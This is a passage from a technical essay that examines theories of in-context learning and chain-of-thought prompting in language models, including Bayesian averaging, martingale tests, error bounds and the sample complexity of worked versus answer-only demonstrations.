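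Take one intermediate step z, as in the telephone example. With infinitely many documents, the training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. The divergence is lowest, at zero, when the two agree after every prompt that can occur. So for the first thing the model writes,

q(z | x, D) = p(z | x, D)

Any step with positive probability extends the prompt to a longer text that can also occur in training. The match therefore holds again for the answer:

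q(y | x, z, D) = p(y | x, z, D)

Summing over the steps the model might write gives

q(y | x, D) = Σ_z q(z | x, D) q(y | x, z, D) = Σ_z p(z | x, D) p(y | x, z, D) = p(y | x, D)

With more steps, the same argument repeats once per step. Now bring in the hidden task. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(θ | x, D) p(y | x, D, θ)

Once we know the task, the demonstrations contain no further information about the new question, because they are independent draws. D drops out of the last factor, and we have

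q(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(θ | x, D) p(y | x, θ)

The model predicts as if it were doing Bayesian model averaging, combining the predictions under every candidate task and weighting each by the task's posterior probability. Hu and colleagues describe the model as estimating the posterior, predicting under each task and then combining the predictions. The proof shows only that the model's outputs match the average, and leaves open how the network computes them.

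The telephone task shows how the model averages its predictions over candidate tasks. Suppose there are three candidates: doubling the country's calling code (prior 0.4), adding one to the code (0.1), and counting the words in the country's name (0.5). The answer-only demonstration "United States, 2" fits all three equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. For Japan, the model therefore gives probability 0.4 to 162, 0.1 to 82, and 0.5 to 1.

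The worked version adds that the United States has code 1. Someone counting words would have no reason to write that, so this rules out the third task, and the posterior becomes 0.8 for doubling and 0.2 for adding one. The probability of 162 rises from 0.4 to 0.8, although the answer in the demonstration hasn't changed. As before, adding the France example leaves doubling as the only possible task.

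The third premise is especially doubtful for real prompts, because people choose and arrange their examples. As Hu and colleagues point out, someone listing animals is likely to name cats and dogs before meerkats. They therefore prove a second version of the result for a more general model, which brings back step-by-step intentions and lets each demonstration depend on earlier ones. Jiang's model is a special case of this general model. The answer is still an average over tasks, but D stays in the last factor, so the demonstrations can affect the answer even when the task is known.

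### The martingale test

The second premise, exact learning, is the hardest to defend for a real model. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one of its consequences in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor that treats its data as exchangeable must have the *martingale property*: for every k,

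q(s_{n+1} = s | s₁, …, s_n) = q(s_{n+k} = s | s₁, …, s_n)

The model can predict the next observation directly, or it can first generate some observations, add them to the prompt, and predict the one that follows. The second prediction, averaged over all the observations the model might generate, should equal the first, because generated observations contain no new information about the coin.

For instance, suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 before any tosses. After three heads in four tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss. If we imagine that toss coming up heads, the prediction for the following toss rises to 5/7, and if we imagine tails, it falls to 4/7. The average of these predictions, weighted by the probability of each imagined result, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as the original prediction.

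A predictor can pass this test without being Bayesian. For example, a running average that gives the latest toss a fixed weight passes, even though its predictions depend on the order of the tosses. Failing is more informative because it rules out any Bayesian predictor that treats the data as exchangeable.

Falck and colleagues gave models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 a record of 50 coin tosses, had them continue it many times, and compared the results with those of an explicit Bayesian model. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the expected range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, models left the range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 differed from the Bayesian model in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

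Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank with more tosses. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closest to the Bayesian rate. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the coin tests.

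They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. A model that goes wrong with probability 1% per toss has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tosses, and a 63% chance in 100. They therefore relied mainly on shorter continuations. Accumulated error explains less well the failures on bell-curve numbers and patient records, which involved 50 and 40 generated observations. None of the tests involved worked solutions, so the results bear on inference about the task and not on chains of thought as such.

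### What the reply costs

Hu and colleagues reply that these findings do not refute their results. Their lemma concerns a model trained on data from their latent-variable model, and commercial models' training data may not fit that description.

This is logically correct, because a counterexample has to satisfy the theorem's premises. But it means that Lemma 1 makes no prediction about ChatGPT or GPT-4, the models Hu and colleagues use to illustrate the benefit of worked demonstrations. If the success of those models counts in favour of the theory, their failures on the martingale test should count against it.

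There is another defence, and I think it would be hard to find a better one without new experiments, but it too has a drawback.

 

The martingale property follows from Bayesian reasoning together with the assumption that order carries no information, which is false for most text. A perfect Bayesian predictor of real documents would predict trends, runs and deliberate arrangement, and it might do the same for a list of coin tosses. The general model of Hu and colleagues, in which demonstrations are dependent, can fail the martingale test and still average over tasks. But allowing for order makes the theory much harder to test, because we would need to know a model's prior over text before we could call any of its predictions un-Bayesian.

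### How far from Bayesian?

Later work measures the size of the departures. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that a model whose predictions change with the order of its demonstrations cannot be an exact Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data. They then work out what this sensitivity costs. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, which ignores order, let q_g be the model's prediction when the demonstrations come in order g, and let q̄ be the average of q_g over orders. Then

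average of KL(b ‖ q_g) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where J is never negative and measures the cost of relying on a single order. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 162 with certainty, and the model gives it probability 0.9 under one order and 0.5 under the other. With logarithms to base 2, the average divergence is 0.576 bits. Averaging the two predictions first gives a probability of 0.7 and a divergence of 0.515 bits. Order accounts for only 0.061 bits, and the rest is error that would remain without it.

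Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 binary observations, the smaller model's predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits on average, and the larger model's by 0.011 bits. But with that much data, Bayesian prediction and simple frequency counting give nearly the same results. They differ most when data are scarce, because a pure counter gives zero probability to any symbol it has not yet seen. The models gave some probability to unseen symbols, and their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the counter's. This is evidence against pure counting, but many non-Bayesian methods also give some probability to unseen symbols.

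By an inequality in the same paper, even an average divergence as small as 0.020 bits allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points between predictions under two different orders. Xie and colleagues saw larger effects in their artificial setting, where the training text was actually generated from hidden concepts. Rearranging the same four demonstrations changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Chlon and colleagues attribute the order effect in their own tests to positional encoding, the component that gives a transformer each token's position.

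The most recent evidence is less favourable. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' beliefs were consistent with one another and matched an independently calculated posterior. Across their scenarios, the models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating on evidence in the prompt. Potash, by contrast, found that the best current models came within two percentage points of the sum over hidden states. Both findings can be right, since a model may combine a fixed set of probabilities consistently and still update badly on new evidence.

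Small models in controlled settings come closer to the ideal. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared small transformers with exact posterior predictions in what they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses this work and concludes that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in such tasks, but cautions that the theorem of Xie and colleagues does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. This roughly matches Lemma 1, which leads us to expect good agreement where the training data fit the premises but gives no guarantee elsewhere.

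### Can attention compute the average?

Even with ideal training data, a transformer can behave this way only if its architecture can do the calculation. Hu and colleagues address a special case of this question in their Proposition 2, which concerns attention, the operation through which a transformer uses earlier text. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then returns an average of the values stored at those positions, with more weight on closer matches.

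In the special case, each step corresponds to a vector of values, equal to a matrix θ times features of the preceding steps, plus Gaussian noise. Inferring the task means inferring the matrix. With a Gaussian prior, the mean of the Bayesian prediction is the same as *ridge regression*, a standard line-fitting method that pulls its estimates slightly towards zero. In one dimension, let the demonstrations supply keys k_i and values v_i, let σ² be the variance of the noise and τ² that of the prior, and let k be the new query. The two predictions are

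Bayesian: k · Σ_i k_i v_i / (Σ_i k_i² + σ²/τ²)

Attention: Σ_i exp(k k_i) v_i / Σ_i exp(k k_i)

These formulas generally give different answers with few demonstrations. According to the proposition, they coincide up to a constant factor as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

In a rough one-dimensional check, the keys are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the values follow the line v = θk plus noise. With unlimited data, the Bayesian prediction at k = 0.5 converges to 0.5θ and the attention output to 0.164θ, or 0.33 times as much. At k = 1 the ratio is 0.31, so the outputs are nearly but not exactly proportional. The proof removes this discrepancy by also assuming that the estimate implied by attention converges to the true relationship between keys and values. It lets the prior variance shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3) as demonstrations are added, whereas a real prior would not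 depend on the length of the prompt. It also requires every value vector to have length 1. My check ignores this requirement, and Gaussian noise makes it impossible to satisfy exactly.

 

Under those conditions, the proposition shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also concerns the limit of unlimited demonstrations, where Bayesian averaging loses most of what is distinctive about it. The posterior has concentrated on one task, the prior no longer matters, and any sound method of fitting a line would reach the same answer. Averaging over tasks makes a difference when there are few demonstrations. With the eight that Wei and colleagues used, several tasks may still be plausible, and the proposition doesn't establish that attention would weigh them correctly.

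## How fast the error falls with more demonstrations

According to Hu and colleagues, the error in a model's answers falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations until it reaches a floor set by the model's training.

### Splitting the error

A model can put probability on wrong answers for two reasons. The demonstrations may not fully identify the task, so even exact Bayesian averaging would leave the answer uncertain (the prompting error). The model may also have learned its training distribution imperfectly (the pretraining error).

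To separate them, let p* be the distribution of answers under the true task, p_D the exact Bayesian average after reading the prompt, and q the model's distribution. Then

KL(p* ‖ q) = KL(p* ‖ p_D) + KL(p_D ‖ q) + Σ_y (p*(y) − p_D(y)) log( p_D(y) / q(y) )

The first term measures doubt about the task and the second is the pretraining error. The third is a mixture of the two, since imperfect training can make doubt about the task more costly. If the model's log-probability for each of the H parts of a solution is within b of the true one, the third term is at most

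H b √( 2 KL(p* ‖ p_D) )

Hu and colleagues count this as prompting error (with a slightly larger constant). When KL(p* ‖ p_D) is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger. With enough demonstrations, the bound on the mixed term is therefore larger than the first term and determines how fast the whole bound falls.

### The bound and its factors

Theorem 7 of Hu and colleagues covers a finite set of tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of demonstrations,

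error ≤ C · H b M e^(−λn) / ( δ √p(θ*) ) + pretraining error

where C is a fixed number that does not depend on the task or the prompt.

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | the separation: the squared Hellinger distance between demonstrations of the true task and those of any task with other answers is at least λ |
| M | the number of tasks that give other answers |
| p(θ*) | the prior probability of the true task, or how common it was in training |
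| δ | the accepted risk of drawing unrepresentative demonstrations, for which the bound may fail |
| H | the number of parts in a solution, counting the answer |
| b | the limit on the model's error in the log-probability of each part |

Only λ multiplies n in the exponent, so the other factors delay the fall in error without changing its rate. With λ = 0.5, for example, a thousand times as many wrong tasks would require about 14 more demonstrations (log(1000)/0.5) for the same guarantee.

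The formula is unreliable when b is close to zero, because it keeps only the mixed term, which is the larger one unless b is tiny. It would give a perfectly trained model no prompting error even with no demonstrations, although such a model can be unsure of its task. Hu and colleagues give a separate bound for a perfectly trained model, in which the error falls as e^(−2λn).

### Where the exponent comes from

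For a wrong task θ and a demonstration s, the likelihood ratio p(s | θ) / p(s | θ*) measures how strongly s favours θ over the true task θ*. The ratios from independent demonstrations multiply, so the posterior probability of θ approaches zero if their product does.

A natural first idea is to show that the ratio is below 1 on average when the true task generates the demonstrations. But its average is

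Σ_s p(s | θ*) × p(s | θ) / p(s | θ*) = Σ_s p(s | θ) = 1

as long as the true task can produce everything that the wrong one can. However different the tasks are, a few rare demonstrations favour the wrong task strongly enough to keep the average at 1. Taking the square root first reduces their influence:

Σ_s p(s | θ*) √( p(s | θ) / p(s | θ*) ) = Σ_s √( p(s | θ) p(s | θ*) ) = 1 − Hel²

This is below 1 whenever the two distributions differ. (The informal explanation in the paper applies this limit to each ratio, but it holds only for the average square root.) Because the demonstrations are independent once the task is fixed, the averages multiply, and n demonstrations give

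(1 − Hel²)^n ≤ (1 − λ)^n ≤ e^(−λn)

Four more steps lead from here to the error.

1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the square root of the combined ratio is at most e^(−λn)/δ, and the ratio itself is at most e^(−2λn)/δ².
2. To cover all M wrong tasks at once, we allow each a failure probability of δ/M. The limit on every ratio becomes M² e^(−2λn)/δ².
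3. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this by the prior odds against the true task, which are at most 1/p(θ*), limits the posterior odds against it.
4. Let W be the posterior probability of the true task together with any others that give the same answers. The Bayesian average gives each answer y a probability of at least W × p*(y), so KL(p* ‖ p_D) is at most −log W. This is no larger than the posterior odds against the true task.

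The square root in the mixed term then turns M² e^(−2λn) into M e^(−λn), which gives Theorem 7.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose there are only two possible tasks, equally likely beforehand, with the same questions. The true task always produces the demonstrations in the prompt. The wrong task produces the same answer to each question with probability 0.5, but the same steps and answer with probability only 0.1. The errors below assume that the wrong task gives a wrong answer to the new question.

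| | Answer-only demonstrations | Worked demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 − √0.5 = 0.29 | 1 − √0.1 = 0.68 |
| Posterior of the wrong task after five | 3% | 0.001% |
| Exact Bayesian error after five | 0.031 | 0.00001 |
| e^(−λn) after five | 0.23 | 0.033 |

After five answer-only demonstrations, the wrong task is 0.5⁵ = 0.031 times as likely as the true one to have produced the prompt, so its posterior probability is 0.031/1.031, or 3%. After five worked demonstrations, the ratio is 0.1⁵ and the posterior probability is 0.001%.

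The larger λ correctly goes with the smaller error, but e^(−λn) overestimates that error about sevenfold for answer-only demonstrations and more than 3,000-fold for worked ones. Each worked demonstration cuts the exact error tenfold but only halves the bound. Since λ can't exceed 1, e^(−λn) never falls by more than a factor of 2.7 per demonstration, even when a single demonstration settles the task, as "France, 66" did for the telephone codes.

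The factors in front of the exponential weaken the guarantee further. For a perfectly trained model and δ = 0.05, the steps above limit the error to log(1 + 400 e^(−2λn)). By this formula, getting the error below 0.01 takes 19 answer-only or 8 worked demonstrations, but the exact calculation shows that 7 and 2 are enough. Much of the gap arises because the guarantee also covers noisy tasks, where some demonstrations are misleading by chance.

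### Different steps, same answers

Hu and colleagues explain that a model doesn't always need to identify the exact task. Their example is a physics problem with Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian solutions that all give the same answer. Tasks with the same answers make the same contribution to the Bayesian average, so uncertainty about which one is true doesn't increase the error. M and λ in Theorem 7 therefore concern only tasks that give different answers.

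M may still be very large, because each set of wrong answers can come with many variants of the steps. Theorem 10 therefore counts groups of tasks instead, with one group for each distinct set of answers. If there are G groups, M e^(−λn) becomes

G e^(−(λ−α)n + α₀)

Here α limits how much the log-probability of a whole demonstration can differ between tasks in the same group, and α₀ does the same for the question alone. The theorem requires α to be smaller than λ.

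Theorem 10's bound uses a smaller count than Theorem 7's but falls more slowly with more demonstrations, so it improves on Theorem 7 only for fairly short prompts. If 1,000 wrong tasks fall into 10 groups, with α = 0.1 and α₀ = 0, Theorem 10's bound is tighter up to 46 demonstrations and Theorem 7's is tighter after that.

The condition on α also excludes the physics example. Since λ is at most 1, α must be below 1, so no worked solution can be more than 2.7 times as probable under one task as under another in the same group. But a solution that adds up forces is far more probable under Newton's method than under Lagrange's. Theorem 10 therefore suits small variations in wording better than differences in method. Theorem 7 shows that the alternatives to the true task can be ignored without this condition.

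### A bound on the chain instead of the answer

The bound of Tutunov and colleagues multiplies together the ambiguities of the demonstrations. If every demonstration has an ambiguity of at most a, where a is below one half, and all contexts are equally probable beforehand, it simplifies to

| q(chain | x, D) − p(chain | x, θ*) | ≤ η ρⁿ, with ρ = a/(1 − a)

where η depends only on the ambiguity of the new question. This is again an exponential fall, and it can be much tighter. In the two-task example, if we treat the tasks as contexts and leave out the intentions, one worked demonstration has an ambiguity of 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. That makes ρ equal to 0.1, exactly the factor by which each demonstration weakens the wrong task.

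The tighter rate holds only if every demonstration makes the true context and intentions more probable than not. This condition is stricter than the one for Hu and colleagues' bound, which allows misleading demonstrations as long as the tasks differ enough on average. Tutunov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to measure the ambiguity of a real solution. They suggest splitting an ambiguous solution into finer steps, because they assume that ambiguity vanishes as a solution gets longer.

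That assumption is doubtful because each new step adds another intention to identify. If a reader could identify each intention independently with probability 0.95, the chance of identifying all of them correctly would fall below one half at 14 steps. The ambiguity would then exceed one half, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The bound also covers only the probability of a single chain. To bound the probability of an answer, we would have to add up the errors of all the chains that lead to it. With about 10²³⁵ possible chains of 50 tokens and ρ = 0.1, we would need about 235 demonstrations just to bring this crude sum down to η. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the answer directly.

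### Are worked demonstrations always better?

Adding steps to a demonstration never decreases the Hellinger distance between two tasks. This suggests that worked demonstrations should do better, but comparing upper bounds on the error doesn't prove it. The earlier Proposition 11 compares the errors themselves and shows that, for a perfectly trained model and any number of demonstrations, worked demonstrations do at least as well on average as those without steps.

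To see why, let D_w be a set of worked demonstrations and D_a the same set without the steps. Averaged over tasks from the prior, and over prompts and answers from those tasks, the error with either set D is

E[ log p(y | x, θ*) ] − E[ log p(y | x, D) ]

The first term is the same for both sets. The second, with its minus sign, is the expected uncertainty about the answer after reading the prompt. D_w contains everything in D_a and more, and extra information cannot raise expected uncertainty. The gain can be written as another KL divergence:

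error(D_a) − error(D_w) = E[ KL( p(y | x, D_w) ‖ p(y | x, D_a) ) ] ≥ 0

The same reasoning applies to demonstrations that include only some of the steps. On average, restoring a missing step never makes the error larger.

For a particular task, however, worked demonstrations can do worse than answer-only ones. Suppose three rules are equally likely: double the number, add two to it, or square it. The answer-only demonstration "2, answer 4" fits all three. If the new number is 0, doubling and squaring both give 0 and adding two gives 2, so an ideal model assigns 0 a probability of 2/3.

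Now suppose that the true rule is doubling and that the demonstration shows its working as 2 + 2 = 4. Someone adding two would write the same thing, but someone squaring would write 2 × 2. The probability of the correct answer, 0, therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the step correctly rules out squaring. If the true rule were adding two, the probability of the correct answer would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and if it were squaring, from 2/3 to 1. The average error over the three rules still falls from 0.64 to 0.46, as the proposition requires.

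Hu and colleagues say that worked demonstrations do worse than demonstrations without steps when the steps contain little useful information, and they give an example from a GPT-4 test covered in a later section. Their theory doesn't predict this. For an ideal Bayesian model, steps that reveal nothing about the task leave the posterior unchanged and so do no harm. If such steps make a real model worse, the cause must be some departure from ideal Bayesian inference.

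The proposition also assumes the ideal posterior for both kinds of prompt. In Hu and colleagues' main model, every training document includes steps, so answer-only prompts never occur in training and Lemma 1 doesn't apply to them. To solve this, they imagine a separate model for each format, trained on documents with the corresponding steps removed. A commercial model is trained on worked and unworked examples in unknown proportions, and it may handle one format much better than the other.

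Hu and colleagues also use the result to justify the long chains that models now write for hard problems, including backtracking and checks. They describe the extra steps as further observations that help the model infer the task. This fairly describes steps in the demonstrations, but not steps the model writes itself.

### The error that demonstrations cannot remove

The pretraining error remains however many demonstrations a prompt contains. Hu and colleagues bound it with the PAC-Bayes method, which compares two distributions over the model's parameters. The first is fixed before training and covers all allowed settings, while the second covers only a tiny region around the trained parameters. The KL divergence between them measures how much training has narrowed down the parameters. For a given amount of data, more narrowing gives a weaker guarantee that the model will do as well on new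 text as on its training text.

The result concerns the model's predictions of the next step in texts like those it was trained on. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average distance from the true distribution is at most about

A + √b / N^(1/4) + S / √N

where N is the number of training documents. A is the error of the best transformer of the given size, and S measures the size of the network, growing with its width and with the square of its depth. The second term falls slowly, since cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many documents. A falls as the network gets deeper. In the construction that Hu and colleagues use, each step has its own part of the network, so longer solutions need a proportionally deeper one.

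The bound's values are far too large to be useful for real networks. Hu and colleagues trained one of their small transformers, which had 12 layers, on 25.6 million tasks. Even if we count only part of S, the last term for this model is about 580 before including the logarithms, while the distance it bounds can't exceed 1. The bound would be useful here only if its unspecified constant were very small. It shows how the error depends on the amount of data but doesn't estimate the size of the error.

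The bound also rests on the questionable assumptions that training finds the best-fitting parameters and that every possible step has at least some minimum probability under every task. Under the rule "double the code", for example, even the wrong answer 163 would need at least that probability for Japan.

The pretraining bound is higher for tasks that were rare in training. To get a bound for one task, Hu and colleagues divide the average bound over training text by the task's prior probability, so a task that is a thousand times rarer gets a bound a thousand times higher. Extra demonstrations can offset the effect of rarity on the prompting error, but not on the pretraining bound.

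Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object to a more basic assumption, that the training documents already have the form of worked solutions. They argue that this may obscure how step-by-step reasoning emerges from ordinary text. In their model, a hidden task generates each document token by token, with no fixed format. For any reply y of r tokens, they prove

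| q(y | x) − p(y | x, θ_x) | ≤ pretraining error + A(x)

Here x is the whole prompt, θ_x is the most probable task given x, and A(x) is the total posterior probability of all other tasks.

In this account, demonstrations help by lowering A(x). Jiao and colleagues show that extra text lowers A(x) on average, and that demonstrations lower it exponentially under further conditions. One of these conditions is that no task is vastly more common in training than another. They attribute the additional benefit of worked demonstrations to decomposition, in which the model solves a complex problem as a series of simpler tasks it mastered in training.

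This bound compares the reply with the task that the prompt suggests, which may not be the one the user intends. If a prompt clearly points to the wrong task, A(x) is low, but the bound only guarantees that the model will do that wrong task well. The theorem on demonstrations excludes this case by assuming that every demonstration points to the same task as the question.

The pretraining term is also no closer to a usable number. Apart from constants, its main part is

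V^(m+2) r / (N m)^(1/4)

for a vocabulary of V tokens and documents of at most m tokens. If documents had only ten tokens and the vocabulary only two, bringing this below 1 for a one-token reply would take about 280 trillion training tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it would take more than 10²²⁵. Jiao and colleagues have replaced the assumption of perfect training with a proof that the error eventually vanishes, but at a scale that no real model could reach.

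### Transformers trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers trained on data they generated from their own statistical model. Each task was a randomly chosen function, and each demonstration gave an input and the function's output, with or without an intermediate step. They trained a separate transformer for each format, with 101 examples per task, and tested each one on new functions with 1 to 100 demonstrations. They measured the squared error of the transformers' predictions, averaged over 100 prompts for each of 10 functions.

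In the first experiment, the function was a neural network with ten inputs and four hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, and the output is a weighted sum of the four results. One worked format showed the four units' values for the given input. The other showed the four output weights, which are the same in every demonstration of a task.

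The second experiment used decision trees. Each tree branches on the sign of one of 20 inputs, then on the sign of another input chosen according to the first result, and so on until it reaches one of eight final values. The worked demonstrations showed the inputs along the path.

In the first experiment, the error fell roughly exponentially up to about 20 demonstrations for all three formats. Showing the unit values reduced the error substantially compared with showing answers alone, while showing the output weights helped only slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that the unit values contain the hard, nonlinear part of the problem. For decision trees, the error fell roughly exponentially up to about 65 demonstrations, and it fell faster with steps than without. With 100 demonstrations, both formats had an error of about 0.12. Always guessing zero would give an error of about 1, since the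 final values have a variance of 1.

Hu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to pretraining error and conclude that the results confirm Theorem 7. They note that answer-only demonstrations had higher average error in both experiments, but that the confidence intervals overlapped. They say this fits Proposition 11, which guarantees an advantage on average but not in every case.

### Could the curves have refuted the theory?

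The logarithmic error curves are straight, which is some evidence against a fall as slow as 1/n, the rate in many noisy estimation problems. At that rate, the curves would have bent steadily.

But Hu and colleagues did not calculate λ for either kind of function, so they could not predict the line's slope. With a different λ, the theory would have fitted a steeper or shallower line equally well. They also identified the floor from the point where the line ended. They describe an exponential fall as a generic consequence of independent sampling when tasks are distinguishable, so many other explanations would imply the same shape.

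Exact Bayesian inference doesn't always give a straight line on a logarithmic scale either. Suppose the output is a noiseless weighted sum of ten inputs, and the unknown weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, an exact Bayesian learner's expected squared error after n demonstrations is proportional to 10 − n, reaching zero at n = 10. On that scale, the curve bends downwards and then drops sharply.

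Theorem 7 also does not apply to these functions, because it assumes a finite set of tasks, whereas the functions' weights and final values can be any real numbers. Hu and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite sets, but the basic version of the extension adds a factor that grows exponentially with n. With one step and an answer, the bound can fall only if every possible step has a probability above 0.37, so there can be at most two possible steps. Another version avoids this factor but requires the closeness condition of Theorem 10.

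We can make the number of trees finite by assuming that the final values are known. This leaves only the choice of input at each of the seven decision points, which gives 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, trees. A tree with one wrong choice at the last level of decisions gives a different output for about one input in eight, so λ is at most about 1/8 for answer-only demonstrations. In Theorem 7, the number of wrong trees and the prior probability of the true one together contribute a factor of about 5 × 10¹³. This factor times e^(−n/8) stays above 1 until there are about 250 demonstrations. The experiment stopped at 100, so no curve in that range could have violated the bound.

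The overlapping intervals are equally hard to interpret, because the shaded bands show the standard deviation over ten runs. They would overlap if some functions were harder to learn than others, even if the steps helped with every function. Comparing the two formats function by function would have shown whether worked demonstrations ever gave a higher error.

The information in the demonstrations may also not be the only source of the gain from steps. The transformers trained on worked examples had to predict the intermediate values during training, and they generated their own intermediate value before each test answer. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three factors.

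A stricter test would use tasks with a known λ and check whether the slope of the curve changes with λ as predicted. Hu and colleagues leave this to future work.

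## How the structure of a task sets the number of demonstrations needed

A theory that predicts how many demonstrations a prompt needs has to describe the steps of the task. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, treat a solution as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before it. They conclude that including intermediate steps in the demonstrations most reduces the number needed when every step follows the same rule.

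### A learner that counts

In their model, the question gives one of k possible states as the starting state. Each step moves to a new state at random, with probabilities set by that step's rule. The state after T steps is the answer, so T counts the answer as a step, as H did earlier. The correct answer is the most probable final state. An answer-only demonstration shows the first and last states of one random run, and a worked demonstration shows every state in the run.

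The learner answers questions using only counts from the demonstrations. With answer-only demonstrations, it counts how often each final state followed each starting state, then picks the final state that most often followed the new question's starting state. With worked demonstrations, it counts the transitions at each step, then answers a new question by following the most frequent transition from each state it reaches.

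The amount of data this needs depends mainly on the *margin*, the probability of the most likely next state minus that of the second most likely. The margin plays the same role as the lead ε in the earlier bound on votes. The chance of picking the wrong next state falls exponentially with the number of observations, and a state with margin Δ needs about log(k/δ)/Δ² observations to keep that chance below δ.

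A state that starts only one demonstration in ten gets only n/10 observations, so the learner needs ten times as many demonstrations as observations. Putting the two together gives the three sample requirements, up to constant factors:

| Demonstrations | Number that is enough |
|---|---|
| Answer-only | log(k/δ) / (μ Δ_Q²) |
| Worked, same rule at every step | (log(k/δ) / T) × (1/(π Δ_P² r) + 1/(π² r²)) |
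| Worked, a different rule at each step | log(Tk/δ) / (q Δ²) |

Here Δ_Q is the smallest margin from question to answer, while Δ_P and Δ are the smallest margins of a single step. The probability of the rarest state is μ at the start of the chain and π in the long run, and q is the lowest probability of any state at any step. The factor r is 1 if the chain starts from its long-run distribution, and smaller if the chain starts far from that distribution and converges to it slowly.

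When every step follows the same rule, a worked demonstration with T steps contains T observations of that rule, which explains the factor of 1/T in the number of demonstrations needed. When the rules differ, the learner must estimate each one separately and gets only one observation of each per demonstration. The learner also has T times as many chances to make a mistake, which adds the log T term. This term has a smaller effect than losing the factor of 1/T. With ten states and δ = 0.05, going from 2 steps to 20 raises the logarithm only from 6.0 to 8.3.

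Suppose there are two states, equally likely initially, and each step keeps the current state with probability 0.9. The margin of one step is 0.8, but after five steps the margin from question to answer is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Since the number of observations needed grows with 1/margin², direct answering needs about six times as many as a single step. Pooling the five steps of each demonstration reduces the number of demonstrations needed by another factor of five, so the terms that contain the margins differ by a factor of about 30.

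Wang, Dong and Lei present the formulas as exact growth rates, but their proofs show only that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail. Comparing the formulas therefore suggests an advantage but does not prove one.

### Two examples with different rules

When the rule differs from step to step, either method can have the larger margin. Wang, Dong and Lei give two examples with two states and two steps. Each pair in the table lists the probabilities of moving to state 1 and to state 2.

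| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, from state 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Step 1, from state 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Step 2, from state 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Step 2, from state 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Start to end, from state 1 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.66, 0.34 |
| Start to end, from state 2 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.36, 0.64 |
| Smallest margin of a step | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Smallest margin from start to end | 0.24 | 0.28 |
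| 1/margin² with steps | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| 1/margin² without steps | 17.4 | 12.8 |

The start-to-end rows come from summing over the hidden steps. In Example A, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If only the margins mattered, direct answering would need 2.8 times as many observations as answering with steps in Example A, and about half as many in Example B.

If both starting states are equally likely in Example A, 50% of demonstrations start in each state, but only 20% are in state 2 before the second step. The rarity of state 2 at that point and the log T in the formula together cancel the advantage of the larger margin, so the two requirements are about equal. But the formula is too strict here, because it requires the learner to get every transition right. In Example A, the most likely first step always leads to state 1, so a learner that has identified that step never needs to know what happens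 from state 2.

A rough calculation for 20 demonstrations, with every state appearing as often as expected, gives the following chances of a wrong answer:

| | With steps | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Example A, either starting state | 6% | 23% |
| Example B, starting from state 1 | 25% | 16% |
| Example B, starting from state 2 | 6% | 19% |

In Example B, direct answering does better on one question and worse on the other, but using intermediate steps does slightly better on average (16% against 17%). The smallest margin determines how many demonstrations are needed to guarantee that every answer is correct, so it matters less when the goal is average accuracy.

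The disadvantage of steps in Example B also comes from the learner rather than the demonstrations. Worked demonstrations include the final states, so a cleverer learner could ignore the steps and count the final states. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' result that seeing the steps never makes an ideal model worse on average.

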